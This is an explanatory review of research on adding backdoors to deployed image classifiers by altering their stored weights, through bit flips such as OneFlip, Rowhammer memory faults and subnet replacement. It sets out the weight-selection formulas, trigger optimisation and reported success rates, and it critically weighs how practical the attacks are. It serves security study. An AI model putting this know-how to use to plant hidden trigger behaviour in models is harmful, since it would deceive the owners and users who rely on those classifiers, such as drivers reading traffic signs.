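# Adding Backdoors to Deployed AI Models by Changing Their Weights: How Practical Is It?

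## What is a backdoor added after deployment?

A neural network computes its answers from stored numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set during training. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to the network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, object or phrase, called the trigger, and then it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Since the first demonstrations in 2017, most security researchers have assumed that the attacker plants the backdoor during training. A smaller group starts with a network that its developers trained honestly and tries to add the backdoor during deployment by overwriting a few weights. The deployment stage covers everything that happens to a model after training: storage, loading and use.

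### A traffic-sign classifier with a trigger

A classifier for traffic signs makes a convenient example. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, trained one on a German collection of photographs with 43 classes of sign, and it named the right sign in 90.85 per cent of the test images. Like most networks it works in layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the rule for a single layer as

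$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ stands for the numbers that come out of the previous layer, $w_i$ for this layer's weights, $b_i$ for offsets that training also sets, and $\phi$ for a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class of sign. The classifier turns the scores into probabilities and answers with the most probable sign. An attacker who changes one weight changes a sum, and through that sum possibly the winner.

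The standard example of a backdoor also comes from Gu and colleagues, who built a US street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits whenever a special sticker was on the sign. A yellow Post-it note was enough, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1 per cent. They added the backdoor through training, but a driver would see the same result however it was added. For digital images, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes adding a trigger with the formula $x' = (1-m)x + m\Delta$, where $x$ is the clean image, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones. The trigger's pixels replace the original ones wherever the mask is 1, and the other pixels stay the same.

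A backdoor requires a tampered network, unlike an adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as probabilities over a set of test images. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y] \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(\mathcal{T}(x)) = \hat{y}]$$

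The classifier is $f$, the correct label is $y$, $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the image with the trigger added, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer the attacker wants. (Taken literally, the second formula flatters the attacker a little. If a test set has ten equally common classes, a tenth of its images belong to the target class anyway, so an accurate and untouched classifier already scores about 10 per cent.)

The attacker needs both a high attack success rate and high accuracy on ordinary inputs. A classifier that labels every picture "speed limit" has a perfect attack success rate, but its owner would pull it from service almost immediately. High accuracy alone is no use to the attacker, since an unmodified classifier already has it. Gu and colleagues assume that the victim accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The owner may never repeat that test after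 deployment, but misread signs would still show up in ordinary use.

When Li and colleagues altered their sign classifier, it lost 0.16 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and assigned 99.35 per cent of triggered test images to the target class. Other attacks can succeed as often but reduce clean accuracy much more. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tested their own method, which overwrites a narrow part of the network, on several image classifier designs. Median attack success on a ten-class image set was above 99.6 per cent for every design, but the median loss of clean accuracy was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16, a wide network, and 9.37 points for MobileNet-V2, a compact one.

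### From the training run to the answer

When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, often called a checkpoint. Copies may pass through a public repository before one reaches the machine that will run the classifier. The file is the first place where someone can change the weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) names some people who could change it: a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the download. Malware with permission to write files could do the same on the user's machine.

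To use the classifier, a program reads the file, and the operating system places the weights in main memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. A 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 weights of 32 bits each. An attacker can also change the weights during loading. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this on Windows and Linux with a variant of their attack that leaves the file on disk unchanged.

Once the weights are in memory, an attacker with sufficient privileges can overwrite them directly. An attacker without those privileges would need to exploit a hardware fault such as Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows. *Deep-TROJ* (2024) describes a variation in which the attacker corrupts the system's record of where each block of weights is stored, without changing the weights themselves, so that the network reads a substitute block.

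On a machine with a graphics processor, the program then copies the weights into graphics memory, and pieces of them pass through small on-chip memories during the calculation. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes hardware monitors against bit flips, lists on-chip memory, cache and ordinary memory chips among the places where an attacker might corrupt weights. The path ends at the classifier's output, and an attacker who can change that output directly doesn't need a backdoor.

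One recent attack falls just outside this classification. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), the attacker plants a dormant backdoor beforehand, then triggers it with a physical fault during the calculation.

How long a backdoor lasts depends on whether the attacker changes the model's file or the copy loaded in memory. A change to the file is loaded every time a program opens it, and is included in every later copy. A change in memory affects only the copy now running, so restarting the service from a clean file restores the original weights. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, therefore regard long-lived services, where one loaded copy answers many requests, as the natural target for memory attacks. They add that such attacks leave no forensic traces. That may be true of the disk, but while the backdoor is working, comparing the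 weights in memory with the originals would reveal the change. A change in memory can also become permanent, as Li and colleagues point out, if a bit flips during the final stage of training and is saved with the model.

### Why bits differ in effect

Memory faults change bits, and what a flipped bit does to a weight depends on how the machine writes the number down. Full-precision models use 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and 23 give a fraction called the mantissa, and the value is

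$$v = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times (1 + \text{mantissa})$$

A quantised model stores each weight in less memory, commonly as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, and multiplies it by a scale factor that many weights share. With a scale factor of 0.01, the stored integer 75 means 0.75. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 0.75. The floating-point values are Li and colleagues' example, and the integer values follow from the storage rule above.

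| Format | Bit that flips | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | sign | −0.75 |
| 32-bit floating point | second-highest mantissa bit | 0.875 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | highest exponent bit | about 2.5 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | lowest bit | 0.74 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | second-highest bit | 0.11 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | highest (sign) bit | −0.53 |

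A weight of 10³⁸ dominates every sum it enters, so the classifier stops working and the attacker fails to preserve clean accuracy. Flipping a low bit of the mantissa has almost no effect. The attacker wants a change between these extremes, and in floating point only a few bits produce one. In the 8-bit format, a single flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps of the scale (1.28 in this example), which prevents extreme values but also limits how much an attacker can achieve with one bit.

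### The attacker's problem as an equation

Qi and colleagues put the attacker's aims into a single expression:

$$\max_{\hat{w}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathbb{B}}\Big[\log f(y \mid x, \hat{w}) + \alpha \log f(\hat{y} \mid \mathcal{T}(x), \hat{w})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}(w, \hat{w}) \le \epsilon$$

The original weights are $w$, and the attacker seeks altered weights $\hat{w}$. The symbol $\mathbb{B}$ stands for the ordinary images the classifier receives, each image $x$ with its correct label $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. The first term, $f(y \mid x, \hat{w})$, is the probability that the altered classifier assigns to the correct sign on a clean image. The second is the probability that it assigns to the attacker's target $\hat{y}$ when the trigger is added. The logarithms penalize confident mistakes heavily, since a probability of 0.99 contributes about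 −0.01 to the total and a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6. The number $\alpha$ sets how much clean accuracy the attacker will give up for attack success. The function $\mathcal{D}$ counts the weights that differ between the two versions, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum number the attacker may change.

The budget $\epsilon$ makes this a deployment-stage problem. Without it, the problem is close to ordinary training on a mixture of clean and triggered pictures, which is roughly what happens in data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples in the training set.

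$\mathcal{D}$ is an imperfect measure of effort, though, because it counts changed weights regardless of the size of each change or how many bits it takes, and treats every weight as equally easy to reach. That is about right for someone who can write to the file, but not for someone who depends on memory faults. Roy and colleagues cite a measurement in which only 0.05 per cent of memory cells were vulnerable. A solution that changes very few weights can still be impossible to carry out through memory faults if those weights are stored in cells that aren't vulnerable.

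### What the attacker knows

To solve the problem, the attacker needs information about the victim's model. In the literature on weight attacks, a white-box attacker knows the architecture (the number, type and arrangement of the layers) and the value of every weight. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not all the values. Li and colleagues' attack is white-box, and Qi and colleagues' is grey-box. Both also assume the attacker has a small set of clean images, but neither needs the original training data.

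Authors define these terms differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves white-box for an attacker who also knows the training data. Its example of a grey-box attacker has the model and its parameters but not the data. By that rule, Li and colleagues' attacker is grey-box too. For an attack on weights, the relevant question is the narrower one of whether the attacker knows their values.

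How hard that knowledge is to get depends on which model the victim runs. Qi and colleagues object that white-box methods require calculating which weights matter for each model, which a malicious script on someone's laptop is unlikely to manage. If the victim runs an unmodified public model, however, the attacker can download the same file and do the calculation on their own computer. Roy and colleagues defend their white-box assumption on this ground, which is fair for public models but gives little support for the assumption when the model is private.

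### More practical than poisoning?

Papers on deployment-stage attacks tend to open by claiming that these attacks are a greater practical threat than attacks on training. Qi and colleagues call them "arguably far more threatening in real-world scenarios" because experts train models in guarded environments, while ordinary people run them on poorly guarded devices. Li and colleagues argue that developers can inspect training data and test a finished model for backdoors before release. A backdoor added after release avoids both checks. *Deep-TROJ* acknowledges that memory attacks need white-box knowledge but still rates them as more practical than assuming access to training facilities. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* repeats the phrase "more practical threat model" almost word for word, and the 2026 work on physical faults makes the same claim.

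The claim is weaker than its repetition suggests. Removing one requirement makes an attack more practical only if the requirements that replace it are easier to meet, and here they are substantial. Li and colleagues' website for their attack, OneFlip, lists four prerequisites: the attacker must run code on the same physical machine as the victim, that machine must have vulnerable memory, the attacker must know the model, and the attacker must be able to feed it inputs containing the trigger. According to TechRepublic's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, their paper concludes that "the practical risk remains low", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of a critical threat.

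The comparison also makes poisoning look harder than it is. An attacker can poison data without entering a training facility. NIST defines data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data, and its examples include text and images that developers collect from the open internet for large models. The attacker has to get bad examples into the training data, while changing a deployed model's weights requires write access to the victim's machine or a well-placed memory fault on it. Which is easier depends on who the victim is and how they run the model, not just on whether the attack requires access to training.

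## How do small weight changes create a backdoor?

An attacker who can change stored weights still has to find which few to change to create a backdoor. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 88 million bits of weights in its 8-bit form, far too many to try every combination. The methods in this section are all white-box, and the attacker searches a private copy of the model before attacking the victim's machine.

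Most of these methods change the final layer, where the arithmetic is simplest. The numbers that reach it are the outputs of neurons in the layer before, and the score for class $k$ is

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j + b_k$$

where $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects it to class $k$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to one weight changes that class's score by exactly $\delta a_j$, so the effect depends on the neuron's output. If the neuron is almost silent on ordinary images, the altered weight barely affects them. If a trigger makes the same neuron respond strongly, the alteration can decide the answer. The attacker therefore needs a suitable neuron, a weight leading from it to the target class, and a pattern of pixels that raises the neuron's output.

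### Ranking weights by their gradients

To narrow the search, attackers use gradients, which are also used in training. They first define a loss, a number that falls as the network gets closer to the behaviour they want. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If that gradient is $g$, a small change $\delta$ in the weight changes the loss by about $g\delta$. The size of the gradient therefore shows how strongly the weight affects the loss, and its sign shows whether to raise or lower the weight. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every weight, so the attacker doesn't have to test the weights one by one.

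The estimate is accurate only for small changes, though, and bit flips are often large. Several changes together can also have an effect that their separate gradients don't predict. The attacks below therefore use gradients to shortlist changes, then refine or test them on the model itself.

In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced Targeted Bit Trojan, which they describe as the first attack to insert a backdoor into a deployed model by flipping bits. They rank the final-layer weights that lead to the target class by gradient size and keep the top ones. Next, they hold the network fixed and adjust the pixels of a square patch, which serves as the trigger, until each neuron behind those weights outputs a value close to 10. Then they hold the patch fixed and adjust the selected weights to reduce two losses at once, one for giving clean images their correct labels and one for giving patched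 images the target label. They compare the old and new weights bit by bit to find which bits to flip.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, an 8-bit ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 91.9 per cent before the attack. Changing 24 weights took 84 bit flips and gave an attack success rate of 91.93 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 82.28 per cent, a drop that an owner might well notice. Changing 97 weights took 413 flips and gave an attack success rate of 93.23 per cent, with clean accuracy at 89.09 per cent. This took about four flips per weight because the refinement step picks whatever new value lowers the loss, regardless of how many bits separate it from the old one.

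Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, cut the number of flips by changing one weight at a time. They first compute a trigger that both excites the important neurons and pushes the unmodified model towards the target class. They then score each weight as

$$F = |g| \times (w_{\max} - w)$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest value the weight can take without changing the layer's scale factor. A weight scores well if the loss is sensitive to it and it has room to grow. (The score is zero for any weight whose increase would raise the loss.) For the top-scoring weight they try 20 evenly spaced values, keep the best, measure the attack success rate, and repeat the process if it is still too low.

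On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' attack needed only two rounds. It changed two weights with 12 bit flips and reached 97.9 per cent success, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1 to 90.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues compare their 12 flips with 413 for Targeted Bit Trojan. This is the fairer comparison because the two attacks then leave similar clean accuracy. Roy and colleagues instead cite 84 flips for Targeted Bit Trojan and 12 for Chen and colleagues' attack, and attribute both to a ResNet-20. The original papers report those numbers for ResNet-18, and the 84 flips come from the version of Targeted Bit Trojan that lost almost ten points of accuracy.

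*Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) reports an attack that uses slightly fewer flips on the same images and architecture. With 10 flips, it reached 98.7 per cent success with no measured loss of clean accuracy. The attack optimises the flips and the trigger together rather than one after the other. The trigger combines faint noise with small shifts in the positions of pixels, which makes it much harder to see than a patch.

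### OneFlip: choose the bit, then compute the trigger

In OneFlip, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Li and colleagues choose one bit first and then compute a trigger to suit it, reversing the usual order. The method also works on full-precision models, where the older searches do badly. When Li and colleagues adapted Targeted Bit Trojan to 32-bit weights, it needed more than 2,000 flips.

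To measure how much a single weight can do, researchers set each final-layer weight of a ResNet-18 in turn to values from 1 to 40 and imitated a trigger by raising the weight's input to 2. For many weights, values up to about 30 gave high attack success with little loss of accuracy. A weight of 10 would suit an attacker well because a mild trigger would then be enough, but one bit flip can't normally produce it. Final-layer weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. In the 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit makes such a weight enormous, and flipping any other exponent bit leaves it below 2. The attacker therefore has to use a weight between 1 and 2 and compensate with a strong trigger.

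OneFlip therefore looks for positive weights that are one bit flip away from that range. Numbers from 1 up to 2 have the exponent 01111111. A weight qualifies if its exponent has a 0 in place of exactly one of those 1s. For 0.75, the exponent is 01111110, and flipping the last bit doubles the weight to 1.5. The weight grows more if the flipped 0 is further left. A weight of 0.1, for example, has the exponent 01111011, and one flip multiplies it by 16, to 1.6.

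Such weights are common. In the CIFAR-10 model, 789 of the 5,120 final-layer weights qualified, with at least 69 for every class. Li and colleagues flip each candidate bit in a copy of the model and discard the candidate if accuracy on the attacker's 1,024 clean images drops by more than 0.1 percentage points.

For the neuron behind each remaining weight, they compute a trigger by solving

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_x L\big(\hat f((1-m)\,x + m\Delta),\; y_t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

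The pattern $\Delta$ and the mask $m$ work as in the earlier trigger formula, except that the mask can now blend the pattern with the image instead of only replacing pixels. $\hat f$ is the network without its final layer, so it outputs the neuron values that the final layer receives. The target $y_t$ is 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for all the others. The loss $L$ falls as the chosen neuron's output rises above the rest. The last term penalizes large masks, and $\lambda$ sets how much a faint trigger matters relative to a strong effect on the neuron. The optimisation depends only on the chosen neuron, so one trigger can be used for every candidate weight that leads from it.

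The last check keeps a weight and its trigger only if the pair succeeds on all of the attacker's images. The whole search took about 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 model and three days for a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Does the trigger need the flip?

Li and colleagues illustrate the attack with a weight that goes from 0.75 to 1.5 while the trigger raises its input from 0.1 to 10. The weight's contribution to the target class is the product of the two numbers:

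| | Weight before the flip (0.75) | Weight after the flip (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image (input 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Image with trigger (input 10) | 7.5 | 15 |

Clean accuracy survives because the contribution is still tiny after the flip doubles it to 0.15 (top row). The bottom row makes the attack look less impressive, because the trigger multiplies the contribution by 100 and the flip only doubles it. The trigger alone produces a contribution of 7.5, which might be enough to determine the output without any change to the model.

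Whether the target class wins without the flip depends on the other classes, because the same neuron feeds every class's score. If another class has a weight of 0.8 from this neuron, it gets 8 from the trigger and beats the target class's 7.5, ignoring the contributions of other neurons. After the flip, the target class gets 15 and wins. However, 0.75 is already a large weight for a final layer, so there may be no other class with a larger one. If the weight started at 0.1 instead, the same input of 10 would contribute 1 before the flip and 16 after it, and the target class would need the flip to win. The input of 10 also seems to be an illustration, since the average output of the triggered neurons reaches only about 1.5 in the paper's plots for CIFAR-10.

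Li and colleagues measured how often the triggers fool the unmodified models. They also ran a more demanding comparison with a universal perturbation, a single pattern optimised to push any image into a chosen class without changing the model. The figures below are percentages, except the accuracy loss, which is in percentage points.

| Images and model | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy loss | Success, trigger and flip | Success, trigger alone | Success, universal perturbation |
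|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45 | 0.01 | 99.96 | 14.26 | 44.15 |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85 | 0.16 | 99.35 | 4.57 | 28.54 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96 | 0.05 | 99.93 | 1.36 | 34.38 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07 | 0.003 | 99.33 | 0.65 | 56.28 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Across the four rows, attack success averages 99.6 per cent, and clean accuracy falls by an average of 0.06 percentage points. The first model is rather inaccurate for CIFAR-10, but the attack also had a 99.93 per cent success rate on a better version with 94.46 per cent clean accuracy.

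OneFlip needs the bit flip, because the trigger alone does little better than chance, which is about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. The trigger-only success rates are averages over many candidate weights, and a few triggers may do much better. The universal perturbation better shows what an attacker could achieve without changing the model, because OneFlip's triggers aren't designed to fool an unmodified one. The perturbation succeeds on a considerable 28 to 56 per cent of images, but an attacker who can flip the bit succeeds on almost every image.

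The older attacks do less well on this test. Chen and colleagues report that ProFlip's trigger alone sent 50.96 per cent of images to the target class on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and 84.63 per cent with VGG-16, where the 16 flips added only about ten points. Roy and colleagues found that the trigger for their own attack on a ResNet-20 succeeded alone on 62 per cent of images with 8-bit weights and 49 per cent with 32-bit weights. After the bit flips on one memory module, those rates rose to 95 and 90 per cent. An attack success rate in this literature means little without the trigger-only rate, and papers often give only the combined figure in the abstract.

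### One flip in a quantised model

OneFlip relies on the large change in a weight's value that flipping an exponent bit can cause, but 8-bit integers have no exponent bits. With the scaling that Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip assume, the stored value 127 represents the largest weight in the layer. A flip can therefore make a small weight about as large as the layer's largest existing weight, but not larger.

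Three of OneFlip's researchers nevertheless claim that flipping one bit can backdoor a quantised model. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, from the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, tests the attack, SOLEFLIP, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The attack succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time on average, and the average loss of accuracy on clean inputs rounded to 0.0 per cent. Like OneFlip, SOLEFLIP picks a promising weight directly instead of searching iteratively over bits.

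According to the supplement, the attack needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. In an 8-bit integer, such a flip can raise a weight by at most 64 steps, about half the distance from zero to the maximum, while on the sign bit it lowers the weight by 128 steps. If SOLEFLIP raises a weight as OneFlip does, its trigger probably has to contribute more of the effect than OneFlip's, so the trigger-only rate matters even more for judging SOLEFLIP.

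### What an attacker gives up for fewer flips

Above all, the attacker can no longer choose the trigger freely. Gu and colleagues could use a yellow Post-it note because they trained their network to respond to it. With Targeted Bit Trojan or ProFlip, the attacker chooses the size and position of the patch, but the optimisation determines the colours inside it. With OneFlip, the optimisation determines the position as well. Li and colleagues explain that a trigger chosen in advance may fail to activate the altered weight.

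The attacker can make a OneFlip trigger fainter by raising $\lambda$. Above the value Li and colleagues used, triggers became nearly invisible, but the neuron's output dropped sharply and fewer weight-trigger pairs worked. They also added the trigger directly to image files in their tests. A sticker on a real road sign would have to survive printing, distance and lighting, which is harder for a faint computed pattern than for a bright yellow square.

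Chen and colleagues found that a larger trigger can reduce the number of bit flips needed. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, an 8-by-8 patch needed 42 flips and reached only 91.13 per cent success, while an 11-by-11 patch needed 3 flips and reached 96.6 per cent. The number of flips didn't fall steadily with size, since the 9-by-9 patch needed 8 and the 10-by-10 patch needed 12. The 11-by-11 patch needs fewer flips than the 8-by-8 patch because it already fools the unmodified model 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25.65 per cent.

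OneFlip can use only one particular bit in each qualifying weight, and that bit must change from 0 to 1. But flipping any one of these bits is enough, whereas ProFlip must flip every bit on its list. This is OneFlip's advantage for an attacker who must match a chosen bit to a faulty memory cell.

An attacker still has considerable choice of target class. OneFlip found qualifying weights for every class in every model, and its reported results average over all classes. The fewest for any class was 27, in the traffic-sign model, before the accuracy and trigger checks removed some. The earlier attacks vary more with the target. ProFlip needed 4 to 12 flips depending on the CIFAR-10 class, and Targeted Bit Trojan's success rate ranged from 80.82 to 99.20 per cent when Rakin and colleagues kept the patch in one corner. Moving the patch elsewhere in the image raised the success rate for most of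 the weak classes, so some of that variation comes from the trigger's position.

*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) also describes an attack that needs only one critical bit flip on average, but it requires access to training, which deployment-stage attacks are meant to avoid. The attacker takes part in training and releases a normal-looking model that the flip turns malicious. Li and colleagues add that the flip makes the model misclassify one specific input, so it doesn't create a backdoor that works on any image with a trigger.

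### Edited in software or flipped in memory?

The accuracy and success figures for Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip come from models that researchers edited in software. They computed the new weights, wrote them into a copy of the network and tested it. This reliably shows what an altered model does, but not whether memory faults would produce the same model.

Most of the bit flips that Targeted Bit Trojan needs can't be made in real memory. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) compares the attack in software with the attack on real memory. For one network, the attack needed 44 flips and succeeded on 95.43 per cent of triggered images in software. On real memory, only one of those bits could be flipped, and success fell to 4.71 per cent. In a larger case, only one of 210 bits could be flipped, and success fell from 89.66 to 8.42 per cent. All 210 target bits in a ResNet-32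 were on the same page of memory because the attack concentrates its changes in the final layer.

OneFlip avoids that problem because it changes only one bit. Li and colleagues flipped bits in physical memory on one machine with DDR3 chips and one with newer DDR4 chips, but they give no separate success rate for the models they altered this way. The 99.6 per cent is best read as the performance of a model in which only the intended bit has changed. SOLEFLIP's supplement and the OneFlip paper list the same 22,918 faulty cells on two machines, so the physical evidence for both attacks seems to come from a single set of measurements.

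Roy and colleagues have since run OneFlip on three DDR4 modules, where unintended bit flips changed other weights along with the intended one. With a ResNet-20, the attack worked well on the least faulty module. On the other two, its success rate fell to 83.2 and 66.7 per cent, and the model's clean accuracy dropped from 90.21 per cent to 77.7 and 64.2 per cent. With VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 93.34 per cent to between 52.5 and 75.2 per cent across all three modules.

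These results may somewhat understate OneFlip's performance. Roy and colleagues gave every method a trigger of the same size in the same corner, while OneFlip normally computes a trigger position to suit the chosen neuron. The fixed position could explain part of the lower attack success, but not the loss of clean accuracy, because clean images contain no trigger.

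## Can it be done without reading the model's weights?

Every method described so far requires a copy of the victim's weights. At the 2022 CVPR computer vision conference, Qi and colleagues presented an attack called subnet replacement, which requires knowing only the model's architecture. The attacker trains a tiny trigger detector in advance and writes it over a narrow strip of the network, whatever that strip contained. The attacker therefore doesn't need to look for existing weights that suit a backdoor.

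### Replacing one path through the network

A convolution layer, the main component of most image classifiers, outputs a set of channels, each a grid of numbers showing where some visual feature appears in the image. The layer computes every channel from all the channels of the previous layer, using a small filter of weights for each pair of input and output channels. Wide networks have hundreds of channels per layer and can usually lose one without much harm. One channel from each layer forms a thin path from the image to a single number just before the final scores.

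The attacker trains a separate network of this shape by solving

$$\min_{\tilde{w}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathbb{B}}\Big[\tilde{F}(x;\tilde{w})^2 + \lambda\big(\tilde{F}(\mathcal{T}(x);\tilde{w}) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\tilde{F}$ is the detector's output, $\tilde{w}$ its weights, $\mathcal{T}(x)$ the image with the trigger added, and $a$ a large number such as 20. The first term penalizes any response to an ordinary image. The second penalizes any response other than $a$ to a triggered one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Neither term uses the correct label, so unlabelled images are enough.

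Next, the attacker overwrites one path in the victim network with the detector. Every weight that carries a signal between this path and the rest of the network, in either direction, becomes zero. In the final layer, the weight from the detector to the target class becomes 1, and its weights to all the other classes become 0. The score for the target class is then roughly

$$s_{\hat{y}}(x) \approx s'_{\hat{y}}(x) + \tilde{F}(x)$$

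where $s'_{\hat{y}}$ is the score from the rest of the network. An ordinary image adds about 0 and a triggered image adds about 20. Since the classifier turns scores into probabilities through an exponential, an extra 20 multiplies the target's odds against any other class by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

The attacker needs to know only the architecture, which determines the detector's shape and where its weights belong. The detector works directly from the image and receives nothing from the victim's other channels, so its output doesn't depend on the victim's weights. Those weights still affect the outcome, because they determine how much the network relied on the lost channel and how high the competing scores can go.

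The detector is harder to train than the equation suggests. For MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, Qi and colleagues got a detector whose outputs for clean and triggered images differed by less than 0.1, and the clean outputs weren't centred on zero. They corrected this in the final layer by raising the connecting weight to 100 and setting the target class's offset to −130. This widens the gap but also magnifies any false alarm. They had to adjust $\lambda$ and the other training settings by hand for each architecture. They also trained the CIFAR-10 detectors on the full training set, although their threat model gives the attacker only a small sample of clean images. A later method, from *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), also builds a path from one neuron per layer but needs neither clean data nor retraining.

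### The accuracy lost depends on luck

Qi and colleagues tested whether one detector works on many models. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models of each architecture from different random starting points and attacked all ten in the same way. For ImageNet, they used one official pretrained model per architecture and put the detector in ten randomly chosen places. They made all these changes in software. The table gives attack success in per cent and losses of clean accuracy in percentage points. Qi and colleagues reported the medians, and the smallest and largest losses come from the individual results in their supplement.

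| Images and model | Median success | Median loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100.00 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 99.74 | 3.45 | 1.36 | 65.45 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 99.65 | 9.37 | 5.85 | 19.30 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.92 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 4.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 100.00 | 5.68 | 2.27 | 18.35 |
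| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 99.91 | 13.56 | 7.78 | 32.91 |

Attack success hardly varies, and it is due to the detector. The trigger alone sends about 10 per cent of images to the target class on CIFAR-10 and under 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, the rates expected by chance. This separates the detector's effect from the trigger's more clearly than ProFlip's result does, because ProFlip's trigger caused much of the attack's success by itself.

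The attack can, however, sharply reduce clean accuracy. One ResNet-110 fell from 93.33 to 27.88 per cent, and two others lost 33 and 23 points. An owner would notice all three, but the median loss for that architecture is 3.45 points, which looks fairly harmless. In its introduction, the paper reports 100 per cent success with a loss of 0.02 points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which is the best result among the ten models.

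Qi and colleagues attribute the losses to the removal of a channel the network was using and to the detector sometimes responding to images with no trigger. The attacker can reduce false alarms by training a better detector, but can't tell which channels a particular victim model depends on without its weights. An attacker who has downloaded the public ImageNet VGG-16 can try many placements offline and keep the one that loses 0.58 points, while one who knows only that the victim model is a VGG-16 has to pick a placement blindly and might lose 4 points.

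### How many weights change?

Consider a convolution layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3-by-3 filters. It has 512 × 512 × 9 = 2,359,296 weights. The detector's channel in this layer has 512 incoming filters, one from each input channel, which makes 4,608 weights. The channel that feeds it has 512 outgoing filters, another 4,608. One filter of nine weights belongs to both groups, so the attacker changes

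$$4{,}608 + 4{,}608 - 9 = 9{,}207$$

weights, or about 0.39 per cent of the layer. Only the nine shared weights do any detecting. The other 9,198 become zero to isolate the path.

The same count over all 13 convolution layers of VGG-16 gives about 70,800 of the 14.7 million weights, or about 280 kilobytes at 32 bits per weight. Qi and colleagues say the detector takes up less than 0.05 per cent of the network's capacity and call its size "byte-level". Those descriptions fit only the detector's own weights, without the zeros around it.

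This is a small share of the network, but it is far more than a few bits. Setting a 32-bit weight to zero means clearing every 1 in it. If about half the bits are 1s, isolating the path in this single layer would take roughly 150,000 bit flips, while OneFlip needs one. Memory faults can't realistically make that many chosen changes. But for a program that can already write to the model's file, or to the weights as they load, 9,207 edits are hardly more work than one. Qi and colleagues accept the larger number of edits for this reason. Subnet replacement therefore removes the need to read the weights only for an attacker who can write to them through software.

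### Triggers in front of a camera

The extra edits again let the attacker choose the trigger freely. Qi and colleagues' standard trigger is a small picture of a phoenix, which they picked before training anything. On the ImageNet VGG-16, a cartoon cat blended faintly over the whole image worked almost as well, with 99.16 per cent success. An Instagram-style photo filter was much harder for such a small network to detect, even with three channels per layer. The attacker could either reach 92.36 per cent success and lose 10 points of clean accuracy, or keep the loss near 3 points and succeed on only 17.97 per cent of images.

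A printed trigger looks different in every photograph, so Qi and colleagues trained another detector on varied versions of the phoenix picture. They rotated the picture in three dimensions to make 125 versions, then scaled them, changed their brightness and pasted them at random positions in ordinary images. One channel per layer wasn't enough, so they used two.

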